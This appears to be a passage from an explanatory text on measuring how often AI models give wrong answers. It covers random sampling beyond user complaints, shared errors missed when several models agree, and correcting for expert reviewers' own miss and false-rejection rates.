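Capture-recapture is still useful as a warning. If independent, accurate reviewers find mostly different errors, that suggests many more remain, though finding mostly the same errors is only weak evidence that few do. To estimate how often a model is wrong, a developer needs experts to check a random sample of its answers, including those nobody complained about.

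Many developers save money by having people review only the answers on which several models disagree. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, tested what this leaves out. Four models searched 15,600 company reports for a particular kind of loan condition. An estimated 5% of the reports where all four found none did contain one, and people who reviewed only the disagreements would never have seen these errors. All 16 of the shared misses that Gun examined came from rules the models had in common, such as which passages they read.

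In the earlier invented example, users complain about 145 of a developer's 100,000 answers, and 50 of those 145 are actually wrong. Experts could check all 145 and a random 500 of the rest. If they find 25 errors among the 500, about 5% of the answers without complaints are wrong, or roughly 5,000 in total. The complaints would then have revealed only about 1% of all the errors. The 5% is an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 7%. At ten minutes per answer, checking the sample of 500 would take experts about 83 hours.

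The complaints are still worth collecting because they can reveal a kind of error so rare that a sample of 500 would probably miss it. The developer can then test for that kind of error directly, as OpenAI does with flagged conversations.

Experts make mistakes too. If d and f are again the shares of wrong and correct answers that they reject, then

true error rate = (share marked wrong − f) ÷ (d − f)

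Suppose the experts catch 80% of errors and reject 1% of correct answers. If 5% of all answers are wrong, the experts will mark 4.95% as wrong. This is close to the true rate, but they will have missed errors in 1% of all answers and rejected another 0.95% that were correct. A developer that uses these experts to train or calibrate an AI judge will pass their mistakes on to the judge, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

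Checkable tasks are a good way to measure d and f. The developer can take its model's answers to maths and programming problems, have a computer mark them, and mix them into the experts' work without showing the marks. The wrong answers are as plausible as the model's real errors because the model produced them. Developers could test critics, debates and ordinary raters in the same way before relying on them for training.

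Experts may be better at catching errors in maths than in medical advice, so error rates measured in maths may not hold for medicine. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a correction goes wrong when its error rates come from a sample chosen for convenience. For medical answers, a developer would do better to take a small random sample and have a few specialists spend an hour on each answer, with access to sources and patients' later outcomes. The developer could then use their verdicts to measure how many errors faster reviewers miss.
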